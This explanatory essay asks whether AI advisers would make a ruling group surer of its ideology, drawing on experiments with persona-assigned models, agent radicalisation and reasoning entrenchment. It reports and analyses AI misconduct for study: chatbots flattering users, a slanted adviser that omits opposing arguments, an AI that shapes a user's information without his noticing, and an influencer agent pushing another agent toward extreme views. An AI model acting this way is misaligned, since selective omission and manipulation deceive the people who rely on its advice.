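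Conlon and Schwardmann asked comprehension questions about each problem. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.36 standard deviations when people had made a mistake on these questions and by 0.19 when they had not. This pattern would fit a chatbot that helps mainly by telling people things they had missed, but the difference was not statistically significant. The chatbot also had a stronger moderating effect on people who used AI at least weekly than on others, which suggests that practice with chatbots does not make people easier to flatter.

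The University of Washington team found that people who knew more about AI were less swayed by the biased chatbots, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. But knowing how chatbots work is different from being good at weighing evidence, and scepticism about chatbots could also make people resist one that was right.

The simulations by Chandra and colleagues suggest that skill at reasoning is not enough protection, since their simulated user reasons perfectly and can still go wrong. She lacks information about how the chatbot selects its facts, and a second source to compare it with. Skilled users might be better at looking for both, or might use their skill to ask questions that get the answers they want. To find out which, researchers would have to measure people's numeracy or political knowledge, then randomly assign them a flattering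 adviser, a critical one or none. They would also need far larger samples than most of these experiments had, for the same reason the motivated numeracy experiments did.

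## What happens when an AI that has been given an ideology does the reasoning?

When researchers tell a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to play a partisan, it judges loaded political messages in a partisan way. It is less clear whether thinking longer makes its reasoning more slanted. In most tests, reasoning step by step pushed models further towards their first view, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce other biases. But none of the experiments described here gave a model an ideology and then varied how long it reasoned.

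A ruling group might well want an AI adviser instructed to share the group's ideology, because it would keep defending that ideology even to members who began to doubt it. A sycophantic adviser follows its user's current view, so it might agree with those doubts.

### Models that play a partisan

The simplest way to give a model an outlook is to assign it a persona by telling it to answer as a particular sort of person. In 2025, Saloni Dash and three colleagues concluded that models with personas show human-like motivated reasoning. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* that this work showed that giving models traits such as a political affiliation or a gender affects their performance on tasks.

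Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, tested six small models with publicly available weights. They told each model to answer as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user, then asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was to endorse a text. The texts were 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of the texts in each set used a persuasion technique, such as name-calling or an appeal to fear.

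On tweets without these techniques, the left-leaning and right-leaning personas gave almost the same average score, 3.36 and 3.43. On tweets with them, the right-leaning persona still averaged 3.43, but the left-leaning persona averaged only 2.41. The gap widened less for news, from about 0.2 points to 0.5.

This shows that a one-line instruction changes a model's judgements, but not that it distorts how the model weighs evidence. The models gave only a number, without reasoning. The researchers also didn't reverse a text's conclusion while keeping the rest the same, as Kahan did with the reflection test, so the personas may simply have disagreed with what the loaded tweets claimed.

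Researchers can also train a model to reason towards an outlook. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for answers that fitted a given political profile. On data from American, European and Swiss politics, reasoning improved the match, although some bias remained. The researchers want such models to represent citizens' preferences in digital democracies, but the same method would let a ruling group train an AI adviser to reason towards the group's positions.

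### Models without a persona

Pate and colleagues tested whether models show motivated reasoning when nobody gives them an identity. They repeated four human studies with models, three of which James Druckman, a member of the team, had co-written. The original studies, published from 2013 to 2016, had 8,558 participants and covered topics such as an energy law, fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts. Each tried to change people's motives. In the energy study, for example, some participants learned they would have to justify their party affiliation, which moved their opinions towards their party's position.

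The researchers gave the same materials to ten models, one reasoning and one non-reasoning from each of five developers. They used a rank correlation to compare how the models' answers and people's answers varied between versions of each experiment. The correlation is 1 if a model and the people put the versions in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

No model matched people closely. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy experiment. Mistral 8x7B reached 0.42 in the same experiment, and one Qwen model reached 0.31 in the experiment on oil drilling and immigration. None of the other correlations was statistically significant. Models came closer to people when rating the strength of arguments in the drilling and immigration experiment, where six had significant correlations of 0.38 to 0.52, but they did not match people's ratings in the experiment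 on tax cuts and education.

The models' opinions also matched their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. In the tax and education experiment, the correlation was 0.90 for people and 0.66 for the best model.

Many results are missing because models declined to give an opinion. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be compared with people in all four experiments, and the reasoning models declined more than the others. They might have shown motivated reasoning if they had answered.

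These findings are compatible with the research on personas. An instruction to justify a party affiliation can't have much effect on a model that has no party. Pate and colleagues suggest that any motives models show may depend heavily on the persona. But when they gave some models demographic traits to match the participants in one experiment, the models still did not respond as those people had.

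The comparison also tests only whether models are biased in the same way as people. A model could consistently favour one side, whatever the researchers did to its motives, and that would not count as motivated reasoning in this test.

### Does an assigned ideology last?

An AI adviser is useful to a ruling group only if it keeps the outlook it was given. In the simulated debates in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), agents playing Republicans and Democrats often drifted towards the underlying model's own bias, even among agents with similar politics. On most topics that bias was towards the Democratic side, so the Republican agents changed their opinions most. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a similar debate about climate change, in which the Republican agent gradually moved towards the neutral one while the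 other two agents hardly moved.

A ruling group that only told a commercial chatbot to share the group's creed might therefore find the chatbot's views moderating over a long conversation. But the 2024 researchers also trained the underlying model further on text it had written to express a particular viewpoint, which changed both the model's bias and the agents' behaviour. A group that could retrain its chatbot would have a more dependable adviser.

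Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* that agents can also move the other way. One agent, the target, played one of 3,309 people whose traits came from a national American survey. The other agent, the influencer, first found out which beliefs mattered to the target, then spent 30 turns trying either to make an important belief more extreme or to promote an unimportant one. In control conversations, the influencer discussed the same beliefs neutrally.

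Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, and how much money and time it would give. They also asked whether it would support violent protest or go to war for the belief. The influencer raised all six measures compared with control conversations, although support for violent protest rose only slightly when the belief had been unimportant. Reinforcing a belief the target already valued had a stronger effect on every measure. Related beliefs also became more extreme, while unrelated ones stayed fairly stable.

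Most of the example beliefs were harmless, even though the result sounds like an ideology hardening. One target valued spending time outdoors, and one of the unimportant beliefs was that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The influencer had also been told to radicalise the target, so the experiment doesn't show that like-minded agents would do this without being told to.

Seckin and colleagues take the spread to related beliefs as evidence that the target was not merely agreeing with the influencer. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model playing an increasingly fervent character would probably make that character's related beliefs more fervent too. The main experiment used one small model, and two others gave similar results. Rewording the question about war changed the answers, apparently because it triggered the models' safety training. The researchers stress that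 AI agents are not models of humans, so the results don't show how easily a chatbot could radicalise a person.

### A theory of how identity steers reasoning

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which longer reasoning could become more biased. The theory is about people, but it treats the human mind as something like a language model. In this theory, people act by completing a pattern, as if answering the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?"

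The theory distinguishes explicit norms from implicit ones. Explicit norms are rules that people can state, such as laws, and they affect behaviour only when someone has them in mind. Implicit norms come from repetition, and people follow them without being able to put them into words. In a language model, an explicit norm is like an instruction in the prompt and an implicit norm is like something trained into the weights. Leibo and colleagues think that implicit norms usually override explicit ones when the two conflict, and that repetition changes implicit norms but reflection does not.

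In this theory, deliberation is a longer chain of thought, in which each step becomes part of the context for the next. A longer chain sometimes helps, as on the bat-and-ball problem, where a short chain gives the wrong answer, ten cents, and a longer one gives the right answer, five. But if an implicit norm tied to someone's identity influences the early steps, the later ones build on them and the chain becomes more biased as it grows.

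Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with the gun-control table from the motivated numeracy experiment. An imagined supporter of gun control reasons roughly as follows:

1. My politics rest on the belief that gun control works.
2. More cities with the ban saw crime fall than rise, so the ban seems to work.
3. To be sure, I should compare the ratios, and they favour the cities without a ban.
4. That is surprising, so I have probably misread the numbers.
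5. The cities without a ban were probably different to begin with, so the ratios are not a fair comparison.
6. The data therefore show that the ban worked.

The fifth step is a reasonable objection to any study that did not assign the bans at random. The reasoner shows bias by raising it only after an unwelcome result and then returning to the raw counts, which have the same weakness. Someone checking the reasoning step by step could easily miss this bias. It would be much clearer if they also saw how the reasoner handled the same table with the headings swapped.

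The researchers wrote this chain of thought as an illustration; it did not come from an experiment. They also rely on motivated numeracy, which most later experiments have not reproduced, although the theory could survive without it. A harder problem is that the theory allows longer reasoning to correct an answer or to distort it, depending on which norm is active. Unless researchers can tell beforehand which norm will be active, almost any result would fit the theory.

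Experiments on models support one part of the theory. If weights matter more than instructions, a retrained adviser should hold an ideology more firmly than a prompted one, and the debate experiments from 2024 suggest that it does.

### Do models that reason longer slant more?

The closest evidence comes from *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the standard view, which Dorst rejects, that a rational reasoner cannot predict which way her own opinion will move. On that view, if models that start out favouring a claim usually end up favouring it more, something other than evidence is changing their beliefs. The score measures how strongly a model's starting belief predicts the later change in that belief, so an unbiased reasoner should score zero on average.

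The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. Another model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly each step supported the claim. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions had a positive score.

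The average score was 0.04 for forecasting, 0.09 for scientific papers and 0.10 for contested opinions. A score of 0.10 means that if one model starts 20 points more confident in a claim than another, the gap grows by about two points with each step of reasoning. An ideology consists largely of contested opinions, so the 0.10 score is the most relevant to a ruling group.

Instructions made little difference. The score averaged 0.072 across all the tests when the researchers told models to think critically and 0.082 when they told them to stick to their first view, figures too close to distinguish. Having two copies of a model debate each other did more, at least on forecasting questions, where the scores no longer differed reliably from zero. But on contested opinions and scientific papers, the scores under debate were still mostly positive.

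Reasoning towards a first view was also associated with worse forecasts. But part of the pattern may come from how models word their views. A model that begins cautiously and states its view plainly at the end will score as entrenched even if its opinion has not changed. The experiment measured the models' own first views, not an ideology that someone had given them.

He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, but they included one, DeepSeek R1. It scored lower than the related model DeepSeek V3 in eight of nine step-by-step comparisons. That is hopeful, but the score is per step, so a model that takes many more steps could still move further overall.

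In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) directly varied how much models reasoned. Seven models worked through 30 management scenarios that test for biases such as anchoring and confirmation bias, and some of the models could use up to 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of thinking. More thinking did not reliably reduce bias. Reasoning models scored 0.03 higher for bias than matched non-reasoning ones, on a scale that runs to 1, but the difference could be due to chance.

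On the scenarios about confirmation bias, all seven models leaned in the opposite direction from people, but five scenarios were too few for this to be conclusive. The amount of thinking also varied less than the token limits suggest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a model thinks for hours.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer on some tasks, which the researchers designed to expose this problem. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high. None of these tasks tested an assigned ideology.

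These studies therefore don't show clearly whether more capable models are more or less prone to entrenchment. Most of the models they tested were small or are now at least a generation old, which makes it even harder to say how the most capable systems would behave.

### A worked example of a slanted adviser

The following example, which uses invented numbers and is not a published model, shows why the length of reasoning could matter even if an adviser never lies.

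Suppose a ruler thinks the creed is 80% likely to be right, which is odds of 4 to 1. The adviser searches for arguments, each of which has a likelihood ratio of 2 if it supports the creed and 1/2 if it opposes it. The adviser reports all the supporting arguments but only half of the opposing ones.

If the adviser finds two arguments on each side, it reports two for the creed and one against. This doubles the odds to 8 to 1, so a ruler who trusts the adviser goes from 80% to 89% sure. If it finds eight on each side, it reports eight for and four against. This multiplies the original odds by 16, and the ruler becomes 98% sure. The evidence was balanced both times, so he should have stayed at 80%.

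A ruler who knows about the filter can correct for it by counting every opposing argument twice, which keeps his confidence in the creed at 80%. But he has to know how much the adviser leaves out. Suppose he hears eight arguments for the creed and four against. If he thinks the adviser drops only a third of the opposing arguments, his confidence will rise to 94%. If he thinks it drops three-quarters, his confidence will fall to 1.5% and he will abandon the creed for no good reason.

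As reasoning gets longer, the imbalance caused by luck shrinks as a share of the arguments, but the slant does not. If arguments are equally likely to fall on either side, an honest adviser will usually find more on one side by chance. With 4 arguments, luck typically creates an imbalance of 2 in either direction, and the filter adds 1, always in favour of the creed. With 16, both effects are 4. With 64, luck accounts for 8 and the filter for 16.

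If the creed is wrong, the adviser will find about two arguments against it for each one in favour, given those likelihood ratios. The table shows what happens in this case and when the evidence is stronger.

| Arguments found | Arguments reported | Trusting ruler ends at | Ruler who corrects for the filter ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for, 2 against | 2 for, 1 against | 89% | 80% |
| 8 for, 8 against | 8 for, 4 against | 98% | 80% |
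| 4 for, 8 against | 4 for, 4 against | 80% | 20% |
| 8 for, 16 against | 8 for, 8 against | 80% | 1.5% |
| 4 for, 12 against | 4 for, 6 against | 50% | 1.5% |
| 8 for, 24 against | 8 for, 12 against | 20% | Less than 0.1% |

When the evidence runs two to one against the creed, the filter cancels it exactly. The trusting ruler hears equally strong cases on both sides, concludes that the question is open and stays at 80%, however long the adviser works. If the ratio is three to one, the filter cancels only part of the evidence, so more reasoning does correct him, but it takes far more than it would with an honest adviser.

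With luck added back in, a ruler with an honest adviser has a 20% chance of coming to think a false creed more likely wrong than right after 4 arguments, a 74% chance after 16 and a 99% chance after 64. With the slanted adviser, the chance is about 17% after 16 arguments and just under a third after 64, and it never rises above a half.

The example assumes that the arguments are independent and all new to the ruler. If his 80% confidence already reflected all eight supporting arguments, only the four opposing ones would be new, and it should fall to 20%. An adviser could prevent this drop by finding supporting arguments he had not heard, and a more capable adviser would probably find more.

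## Would a ruling group that reflects with AI become surer of its ideology?

A ruling group with honest AI advisers would probably correct many of its factual errors, but it might become surer of the values its factual claims had supported. If it chose advisers for their loyalty, it could become surer of both its factual claims and its values. Nobody has observed such a group, so both sides of the argument rely on extrapolation.

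A ruling group whose factual claims are true should grow more confident in them as it examines more evidence. The worry is that the group would grow more confident whether or not its claims were true.

### The argument for entrenchment

The argument that reflection would entrench the ideology has four premises:

1. The group is already committed to its ideology.
2. Its members think alike, so nobody inside it argues the other side.
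3. It chooses its AI advisers and can replace any it dislikes.
4. Extra reasoning power mostly helps people defend what they already believe.

A ruling group is committed to its ideology almost by definition, although some members may only profess it to keep their posts. An AI adviser can't deepen a conviction those members don't have. For sincere members, the evidence that people engage in motivated reasoning is fairly good, since even Danish councillors and aid officials misread tables whose results they dislike.

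The evidence that like-minded members would harden one another's views is thinner, and comes largely from the small discussion experiment in Colorado. The way a group takes power may also affect who is in it. People willing to seize power are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), according to *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A narcissist would presumably hate to hear that his cause rests on a mistake, but he might also drop the cause quickly once it stopped serving him.

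A ruling group can choose its advisers, and this matters even if they are all honest. Suppose the creed is false, and five independently built AI systems each have a 20% chance of endorsing it by mistake. The chance that at least one endorses it is then 67% (1 - 0.8⁵). If each system would endorse a true creed 80% of the time, a single endorsement should multiply the group's odds on the creed by 4, but one endorsement and four rejections should divide them by 64. A group that dismisses the four rejections as biased and listens only to the endorsement will become surer of the creed when it should have become much less sure.

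More accurate advisers make it harder to find one that endorses a false creed. If each of the five has only a 5% chance of endorsing it, the chance that at least one does falls to 23%, and a group that wanted agreement would usually have to order an adviser to agree. Whether rulers would want agreement has to be extrapolated from experiments. In one set, people preferred flattering chatbots, and in another they slightly preferred an ordinary one.

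The claim that greater reasoning power entrenches ideology has the weakest support. Most experiments have not found that numerate people are more biased, and ordinary chatbots moved people away from their initial leanings. *How AI can fuel confirmation bias* suggests that AI might be especially effective at producing elaborate justifications for what people already believe or want to believe, but this is a hypothesis.

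A ruling group that picks a slanted AI adviser can become surer of its ideology without reasoning badly. An adviser that leaves out half of the opposing arguments can make even an unbiased listener surer. With an honest adviser, the group becomes surer of a false claim only if its members discount what they hear.

### The case that secure rulers would want the truth

Some people who write about AI risk expect secure power to make a ruler wiser. They imagine a ruler with no rivals and an obedient, honest, superintelligent AI adviser, one far better at reasoning than any human. Their argument is about the motives behind motivated reasoning.

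Past rulers could lose power, and many who lost it also lost their lives. They also depended on other people's labour. Russian nobles would have impoverished themselves by freeing their serfs, so they had a reason to believe that serfdom was just. A ruler whose AI systems defended him and produced whatever he wanted would have no such reason. He could make his subjects rich at almost no cost to himself, so he would not need to believe that they deserved to be poor. In Kunda's terms, his directional goals would weaken, and accuracy goals would have more influence on his reasoning.

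A ruler with an honest AI adviser would also be better informed. A Soviet regional party chief once promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals to do it that output later collapsed. Subordinates have reasons to hide such things, but an honest adviser with access to the figures would report them.

Today's chatbots flatter users without anyone asking them to. Optimists expect this to fade, because a system that can devise new technology has to be good at telling truth from wishful thinking. A superintelligent adviser would then flatter the ruler only if he told it to. Ordinary self-deception works because people don't notice it, but the ruler would find it hard to overlook his own instruction to leave out bad news.

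The ruler would also have plenty of time to reconsider. Critics would keep calling him a tyrant, and he might eventually ask his AI adviser whether they had a point. Few people deliberately prevent themselves from ever changing their minds, since that means giving up a freedom. Even optimists concede that rulers tend to surround themselves with flatterers and double down on bad decisions, so they expect improvement over decades more than in the first few years.

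Some evidence fits this account. Experienced Danish councillors became more biased when they had to justify their answers, perhaps because they feared looking inconsistent. A ruler who answered to nobody would not have that fear. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* reports that people held conspiracy beliefs with less conviction after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on the uncertainties. However, students who felt powerful took less advice in experiments, which is evidence against the account.

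Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, argued in a 2024 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that honest AI would show leaders where false beliefs defeat their own aims. This is a case for optimism that does not require rulers to become better people. One of his examples is hostility to vaccines among American conservatives, which killed conservatives disproportionately and so reduced the number of conservative voters. He thinks even an AI built by conservatives would tell them this if it were honest.

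Shulman makes a similar point about the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Local officials in China may have been slow to pass information to their superiors because they wanted to protect their careers. An AI that forecast the damage to the party's reputation would have given the national leadership a strong reason to act. Shulman expects top leaders to trust such advice because their allies or subordinates would have built the AI or at least checked it. The leaders could also act on it without first persuading the public.

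Self-interest gives a ruling group a reason to correct false beliefs that hurt it, but other false beliefs are useful to it. A group that believes its critics are foreign agents has an excuse to imprison them. Correcting the belief would only take that excuse away, so the group has no selfish reason to ask the AI about it.

### How rulers could avoid the truth without ordering lies

Critics of the optimistic view reply that rulers have always preferred yes-men and would reject an adviser that second-guessed them. They also doubt that safety removes the important motives for biased reasoning. Many people who face no physical danger still worry about what others think of them, and a dictator would want to keep his reputation and think well of himself. If he has jailed or impoverished people in the name of the ideology, giving it up means admitting that he did so for nothing. That admission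 is more painful the more harm he has done, and no army or AI can protect him from that pain. The argument from security also fits a single ruler better than a ruling group, whose members may still fear one another.

Comfort might not lead to reflection. One critic argues that a three-year-old who got whatever he asked an AI for, and faced difficulties only when he requested them, would be unlikely to grow into the best version of himself. Adults often examine their lives only when something has gone wrong and they can no longer distract themselves, and a superintelligent AI could supply endless distractions.

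Having centuries to reflect does not guarantee that a ruler will do so. Optimists can argue that he needs to ask for the truth only once. If he has a 2% chance each year of requesting a full and honest review of his beliefs, there is an 87% chance that he will do so within a century. But he might first ask for something that ends his curiosity, such as an adviser that never challenges him. If that is also 2% likely each year, his chance of ever requesting the review is only about 50%, however long he rules. If it is 4% likely, his chance falls to about a third. Nobody knows the real probabilities.

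A ruler can also miss the truth because of how he phrases his questions. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people's narrow queries limited how far they updated their beliefs, whether they used Google or ChatGPT. Prompting people to correct for this had little effect, but search engines and chatbots designed to give broader answers did encourage updating. Suppose a member of a ruling group asks an AI adviser how one-party rule has helped the economy. An accurate list of the ways it has helped would leave him surer, even though he had not asked for flattery. Whether he also heard about the harm would depend on how broadly the adviser answered.

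Shulman describes how people might ask for propaganda without admitting it to themselves. He observes that few people want a service that openly promises to lie to them, and that even the Soviet party called its newspaper *Pravda* ("truth"). But someone might decide that his religion or politics is certain, notice that honest AI tends to weaken people's commitment to it, and ask an AI to help him keep his good values. The AI would then shape what he reads and whom he talks to, and might soon stop him thinking about how he had set it up. Contrary to the optimists' argument, he would remember asking only for moral support.

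Rulers might also entrench themselves by accident. Suppose a ruling party scores people for loyalty, and an AI system finds ways to raise the scores. People who sincerely believe the party line may score higher than those who pretend to, so the system would turn people into sincere believers, and the next leaders would come from among them. Shulman also imagines Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AI systems weaken users' faith and others strengthen it. They would probably choose the ones that strengthen it, use those systems themselves, and compete to show greater devotion.

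In that case the ideology can become more extreme without any individual wanting it to, because each decision looks prudent to someone who already holds the faith. This is a hypothetical scenario, and Shulman's own best guess is much more hopeful. He expects AI to greatly improve people's understanding on balance, so that they largely converge on the truth about empirical questions, but he does not extend that prediction to questions that have no empirical answer.

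### Facts and values in an ideology

An ideology contains factual claims, such as that one-party rule brings faster growth, and ultimate values, such as that national unity matters in itself. Some claims sound like values but are factual, such as that one-party rule keeps a nation united.

The table uses invented numbers to show how honest advice could affect a group that supports one-party rule for the sake of both growth and unity. One point is how much the group values one percentage point of annual growth.

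| What the group believes one-party rule contributes | At first | After correction on growth | After correction on growth and unity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | +2 | -1 | -1 |
| National unity | +3 | +3 | -2 |
| Total case for one-party rule | +5 | +2 | -3 |

When the group learns that one-party rule slows growth, its case for the policy weakens but survives. When it also learns that one-party rule divides the nation, for example because censorship hides grievances until they turn into violence, the case fails. The second correction matters so much because the group still values unity. An adviser may therefore be able to change the group's policy without changing its values.

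After the correction on growth, the group could come to care more about unity and count it as 6 points instead of 3, which would restore the original total of +5. No evidence about growth would contradict this, and the members might sincerely feel that they had discovered what mattered to them all along. When the figures were unwelcome, experienced Danish councillors did something similar by arguing from fairness or another consideration. The group could also redefine unity as outward obedience, which one-party rule does produce. Honest advice about facts could then leave the group surer of its values than before.

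In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill ask whether people with power would agree about what is good after reflecting with superintelligent help. They think AI will do a great deal to resolve factual disagreements. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better forecasts could settle their disagreement. AI could also point out errors in reasoning that people recognise once they see them, such as applying a principle to one group and not to another.

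But they don't expect this to settle disagreements about values, and they compare moral reflection to a walk. People who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles (17 centimetres and about 1.7 miles, if their directions differ by one degree). People may agree about the value of health or wealth now because nobody has reflected very much yet.

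People can also reflect by different methods, and there may be no neutral way to choose among them. They have to decide:

- how to resolve contradictions among their own preferences
- how much weight to give intuitions, compared with simple and general principles
- which arguments should count as persuasive
- how far from their original views they are willing to go

A ruling group that trusts its founding intuitions and refuses to move far from them could reflect for a century without making a factual or logical mistake and still keep its central values. Another group that started with the same values but trusted general principles over its intuitions could abandon those values.

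Comparing reflection to a walk does not support entrenchment, because someone who keeps walking leaves his starting point, whichever direction he takes. If reflection is open-ended, it should make a group's future values harder to predict, and it need not make the group surer of its present ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill also set a very demanding standard: whether most powerful people would converge on the correct moral view and act on it. A group could give up a cruel ideology and still fall far short of that.

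Entrenchment is more likely if the group restricts its reflection, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think people may. Some would accept only reflection that cannot contradict a particular starting belief, such as a religious doctrine. Politicians already do something like this when they pick advisers who share their views and ask them how to put those views into practice, not whether they are mistaken. Other people may not want to reflect on values at all. Someone choosing a birthday present for his partner might suspect that enough reflection would lead him to conclude that she deserves no special treatment, but he would probably buy the present anyway.

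Having an adviser explain the argument may not help. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) expects that people would often not believe their AI if it told them surprising moral truths, and would generally not care even if they did believe it, since people pay little attention to expert opinion on non-factual questions.

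This may be too pessimistic. Students who took a class on the ethics of eating meat changed both their opinions and some of their purchases, although people in experiments seldom changed a moral choice after reading reasons against it. But the students were not defending a movement that could expel them for changing their minds.

Outside pressure has also changed convictions. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and today most Mormons disapprove of the practice. A ruling group with secure power would escape such pressure, and so would lose one reason to defend its ideology against critics and one reason to reconsider it.

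### Advisers that hold people to their convictions

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, by the philosopher Lang (2025), examines a problem for AI advisers that help people live by their own values. Such an adviser would model both the user as he is and the person he wants to become, then advise him on how to close the gap. But people's aspirations change. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold the user to the values he started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever he values now. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

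Suppose a member of a ruling group tells his AI adviser that he no longer believes in the cause. The adviser might have misunderstood him from the start, he might really have changed his mind, or he might be making excuses because loyalty has become difficult. An adviser anchored to his earlier views would tend to treat his doubt as weakness and remind him of what he used to believe. An adviser that followed his current views would help him leave, but it would also have followed him if he had become more extreme.

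Lang's solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together. The adviser asks what has changed, points out conflicts between what the user says and does, and requires reasons before it accepts new values, with more required when the change is sudden, large and poorly explained. This seems sensible for someone who gives up a diet after one bad day, but it could make it harder for a committed ideologue to change his views than to keep them. A person who has just seen what his policies did to a village may change his views suddenly and have trouble explaining why.

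Lang considers someone who sincerely wants to eliminate disability, by forced sterilisation if necessary, and asks whether a personal AI adviser would strengthen that conviction. One could accept this as a drawback of a useful technology, or refuse to serve such views. Lang instead argues that an adviser that makes people examine themselves will tend to weaken bad values, and that people give up a bad value more decisively after taking it seriously and finding that it leads to failure.

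This reply depends on self-examination having that effect. A person who wants to serve the ideology more faithfully might learn from his adviser only that he has been too lenient, and become harsher to match his ideal. Lang acknowledges a related risk, that people could shut themselves away with their own values. He expects most advisers to send their users out to meet other people, but concedes that this depends on what the user aspires to. He also assumes that people choose their advisers freely in a market, so his defence may not hold for advisers that a party assigns to its members.

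An AI adviser might also push the group towards the adviser's own values. If its developers built it to value consistency, it might point out each contradiction in what a ruler said until he revised his views. Other developers could build one that told him, perhaps truthfully, that he would be happier if he took up Confucianism or Christianity. Even an adviser with no agenda would have to choose whether to follow a ruler's sober or drunken orders when they conflicted, and its choice would affect the kind of person he became.

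*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines belief offloading as people handing over the forming and maintaining of their beliefs to an AI. If a ruling group did this, it could weaken the members' original ideology without correcting it. They might become just as sure of the AI's outlook, while knowing less about how they came to hold it.

### How many disagreeing equals does reflection need?

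Subordinates who depend on a ruler will rarely press him hard about his values, but people who share power with him can. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) considers how many power-holders would give the best chance of a good future. It estimates that going from one power-holder to between 10 and 100 would bring most of the improvement in reflection that comes from exposure to equals who disagree. Its overall optimum is much higher, from 10,000 to a million, because it also counts other benefits, such as the chance that one power-holder has unusually good values and can bargain for them. The essay describes its models as simple and its figures as very sensitive to guesses.

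An invented example shows why the first few dozen members could matter most, and how selecting members for their ideology could undo that benefit. Suppose each member would independently raise a particular objection with some fixed probability. The table shows the chance that at least one does.

| Number of members | If 5% of members would object | If 0.1% of members would object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
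| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

In a varied group, adding members after the first hundred does little to increase the chance that someone raises the objection. A hundred members of a party that admits only believers are less likely to raise it than ten people from a more varied population.

Forethought's estimate assumes that power-holders differ from one another as much as people picked at random from the world's population. The author calls this especially unrealistic for small groups, because people who take power together are likely to come from similar backgrounds. A dictator and his close advisers, or officials from a single administration, might challenge one another little more than yes-men challenge a lone ruler. In that case, adding a second group with a different outlook would help more than enlarging the first. The members also have to spend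 time with people who disagree with them, instead of retreating to their friends and to AI systems that flatter them.

AI could in principle replace the missing opponents. A ruler could tell an AI adviser to make the strongest case for every known system of values and to invent new ones. The essay's guess is that between one in 10 and one in 10,000 power-holders would do this. At those rates, the chance that a group of ten includes at least one such person is between 0.1% and 65%. A group selected for its certainty would probably be nearer the low end.

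It is hard for a ruler to have both equals who disagree with him and the security that optimists think makes rulers honest. A colleague with enough power to contradict him safely may also have enough power to remove him. A lone ruler has no such colleague to fear, but he also has nobody to argue with him.

### When each outcome is likelier

A ruling group is most likely to correct a false factual belief when the error hurts the rulers themselves soon enough for them to notice, as with a false belief about vaccines or crop yields. But no adviser can test, within the rulers' lifetimes, a claim that future generations will be grateful. When other claims fail, the group can shift its confidence to claims like this one that cannot be tested.

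The order of events also matters. If honest advisers reach the rulers before loyalty tests begin, the rulers may learn that parts of the ideology are false while they can still say so. If loyalty tests come first, the people who later consult the advisers will be the least likely to ask awkward questions. The ideology also becomes harder to correct once the group has done serious harm in its name.

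The rulers should be less likely to become entrenched in their ideology if the AI adviser raises points they have not asked about, and if several members of equal standing disagree and cannot be expelled for it. They are more likely to become surer if subordinates choose the adviser's instructions for them, because then no ruler has to remember asking for flattery.

Good advice could also make the group govern more competently while believing in its ideology more firmly. Suppose an honest adviser corrects the group's economic mistakes and the country prospers. The group may take the prosperity as proof that one-party rule works, though the adviser deserves the credit. It would then become surer of its ideology unless somebody asked the adviser how much of the growth would have happened under a different government.
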